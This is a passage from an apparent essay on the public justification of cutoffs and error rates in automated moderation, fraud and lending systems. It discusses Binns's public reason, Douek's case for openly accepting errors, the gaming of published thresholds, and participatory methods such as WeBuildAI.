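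The concern also applies to governments today. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes "invisible policymaking" through design choices at US agencies and cites the Social Security Administration's new automated tools. Engstrom and Ho (2019) are more optimistic about such tools and want to encourage agencies to adopt AI while building ways to hold them accountable, including an oversight board.

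### Reasons that everyone could accept

Public procedure determines who gets to speak, but not which reasons are good enough, a question Binns addresses in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). An organisation that makes automated decisions owes an account of them to the people affected, but those people may reasonably disagree with it about evidence and morality. Binns draws on the idea of public reason from political philosophy, which is roughly that rules that bind everyone should rest on reasons all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or view of the good life.

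This would rule out some defences of the numbers in the table. Meta can tell a user who lost money that a stricter cutoff would have closed honest shops, and the user might accept that as a fair reason while still disagreeing. But the user has no reason to accept the defence that a ban would have taken the company over its limit for lost revenue. Pointing out that other regulators use 0.09 is also not enough, unless someone can explain why those regulators were right.

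But public reason rarely narrows the choice to a single cutoff. Two people who both care about free expression and safety from threats may want different cutoffs, one 0.6 and the other 0.8, and each can give reasons the other understands. Binns's test can therefore rule out a justification, but people still need a fair way to choose among the cutoffs whose justifications pass.

### Accepting errors openly

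Douek argues that because large platforms cannot avoid mistakes, they should decide which errors they prefer, say so publicly and defend the choice. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than a million pieces of content a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. Even if 99% of those decisions were right, it would have made over 10,000 mistakes a day.

In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' ads continued to run. Much of the problem was how many volunteers it was worth obstructing to stop one scammer, and a debate about whether the ban was right in principle would have missed that question.

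There is some evidence that candour works. When platforms sent reviewers home that spring, they warned that they would rely more on software and make more mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that usually criticises automated moderation, accepted the decision in the circumstances and focused on making sure it was temporary. Douek also points to spam filters, which delete some legitimate messages. Early critics worried about free speech, but most people now accept the loss.

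Spam is an easy case, however, because nearly everyone agrees that it should be filtered out, and anyone's message might end up in the junk folder by mistake. People are less likely to accept errors that fall mainly on one group, whether or not they belong to it. Speakers of Palestinian Arabic could reasonably reject an overall error rate that looks low because the classifier works well in other dialects. An honest account of a classifier's errors would therefore have to show which groups they affect most.

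Douek would leave most of the balancing to companies. Governments can't review speech at this scale, they adapt slowly, and in many countries the constitution bars them from restricting offensive but legal speech. There is also good reason to distrust officials who want to decide what their critics may say. Regulators should instead require companies to publish how their systems perform, then send in auditors to check, much as they do with a bank's controls. Publication should be compulsory because a company that volunteers its error rates invites criticism that its more secretive rivals escape.

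This is a strong defence of company discretion over lawful speech, but it doesn't apply to all ten cases. Democracies routinely regulate lending and fraud, where the danger of political censorship is much smaller. An audit can only confirm an error rate, so someone other than the auditor has to decide what rate is good enough.

Another defence of discretion is that companies and experts know more. A file-sharing company knows how much abuse material its users upload, and a statistician can estimate how easily an attacker could identify a patient. That knowledge is a good reason to let them measure errors and adjust the software, but it gives them no special insight into how many wrongly blocked photographs are as bad as one missed abuse image. A company that profits from one of the errors is a particularly poor judge of that question. Jeffrey's polio vaccine example also separates estimating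 how likely an error is from judging how bad it would be.

### Gaming, cost and false precision

Companies often object that people will exploit a published threshold. The risk depends on what else those people can see. A fraudster who learns that Meta bans advertisers at 95% gains little, because he doesn't know his own score. If he could also submit test ads and read their scores, he could rewrite his ad until it passed. Stewart's limit of 50 queries would not stop a simple search, because it takes only about seven queries to find the required income to within $1,000 on a scale from zero to $100,000. Such a search is harmless when a loan applicant has to prove her income. For fraud detection, Stewart would restrict access to licensed representatives.

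Companies can also cheat. A lender might program its test system to behave better than the real one, as car makers have done in emissions tests. Stewart therefore proposes unannounced checks by regulators.

The time required is a stronger objection to public consultation than to publishing cutoffs and error rates. Stating a cutoff takes almost no time, and measuring error rates on a sample takes a modest number of working hours for each language and policy. A consultation takes months, and engineers may retrain a model every few weeks. A cutoff of 0.8 approved by a regulator might produce twice as many wrongful removals after the next update.

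Setting a limit on errors, such as allowing at most 1% of 17-year-olds to pass an age check, avoids this difficulty because engineers can move the cutoff whenever the software changes. The public would be debating a number it could understand, though someone independent would still have to measure the errors.

False precision is harder to avoid. A reported risk of 0.09 sounds exact, but it depends on what the attacker already knows and which people the expert counts. A cost ratio of 19 to 1 depends on whether the scores are calibrated. Douek declines to offer a mathematical formula for balancing interests online and prefers open argument and experiment. But someone still has to enter a number in the software, so refusing to discuss numbers publicly leaves that choice to the engineers. It is better to publish the number with its assumptions and a range.

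### Letting affected people set the trade-off

Some researchers have asked the people affected to choose. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that help people in need. The charity had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Sending it to the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but poorer neighbourhoods may be further away.

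Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and a program used their answers to model each person's priorities. When a donation arrived, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The system gave each recipient points based on its place in each ranking and recommended those with the most points.

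Participants generally felt that the models represented their views. The researchers also found that the process made the system distribute food more fairly and revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. But the group was small and its members largely shared the charity's aims. Advertisers and fraud victims would have much less in common, and a platform with a billion users would first have to decide whom to invite.

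Later researchers question whether preferences should be added up at all. In *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?* (2020), Robertson and Salehi use school assignment to argue that satisfying individual preferences can work against social justice when places at good schools are scarce. Families may need a way to demand better schools, which ranking the existing ones doesn't give them. Similarly, a panel that chooses between two cutoffs for an Arabic classifier can't ask for a better classifier unless the organisers allow it.

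The method of combining answers also affects the result. Suppose three people are setting the cutoff for removing threats. Two think a missed threat is as bad as a wrongful removal, and the third thinks it is 19 times as bad.

| How the organisers combine the answers | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Take the middle person's answer | 0.50 |
| Average the three cutoffs | 0.35 |
| Average the three cost ratios | 0.125 |

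All three methods are easy to defend, and the strictest and loosest cutoffs would lead to very different decisions about the same posts. The organisers should therefore choose and explain the method before they see the answers.
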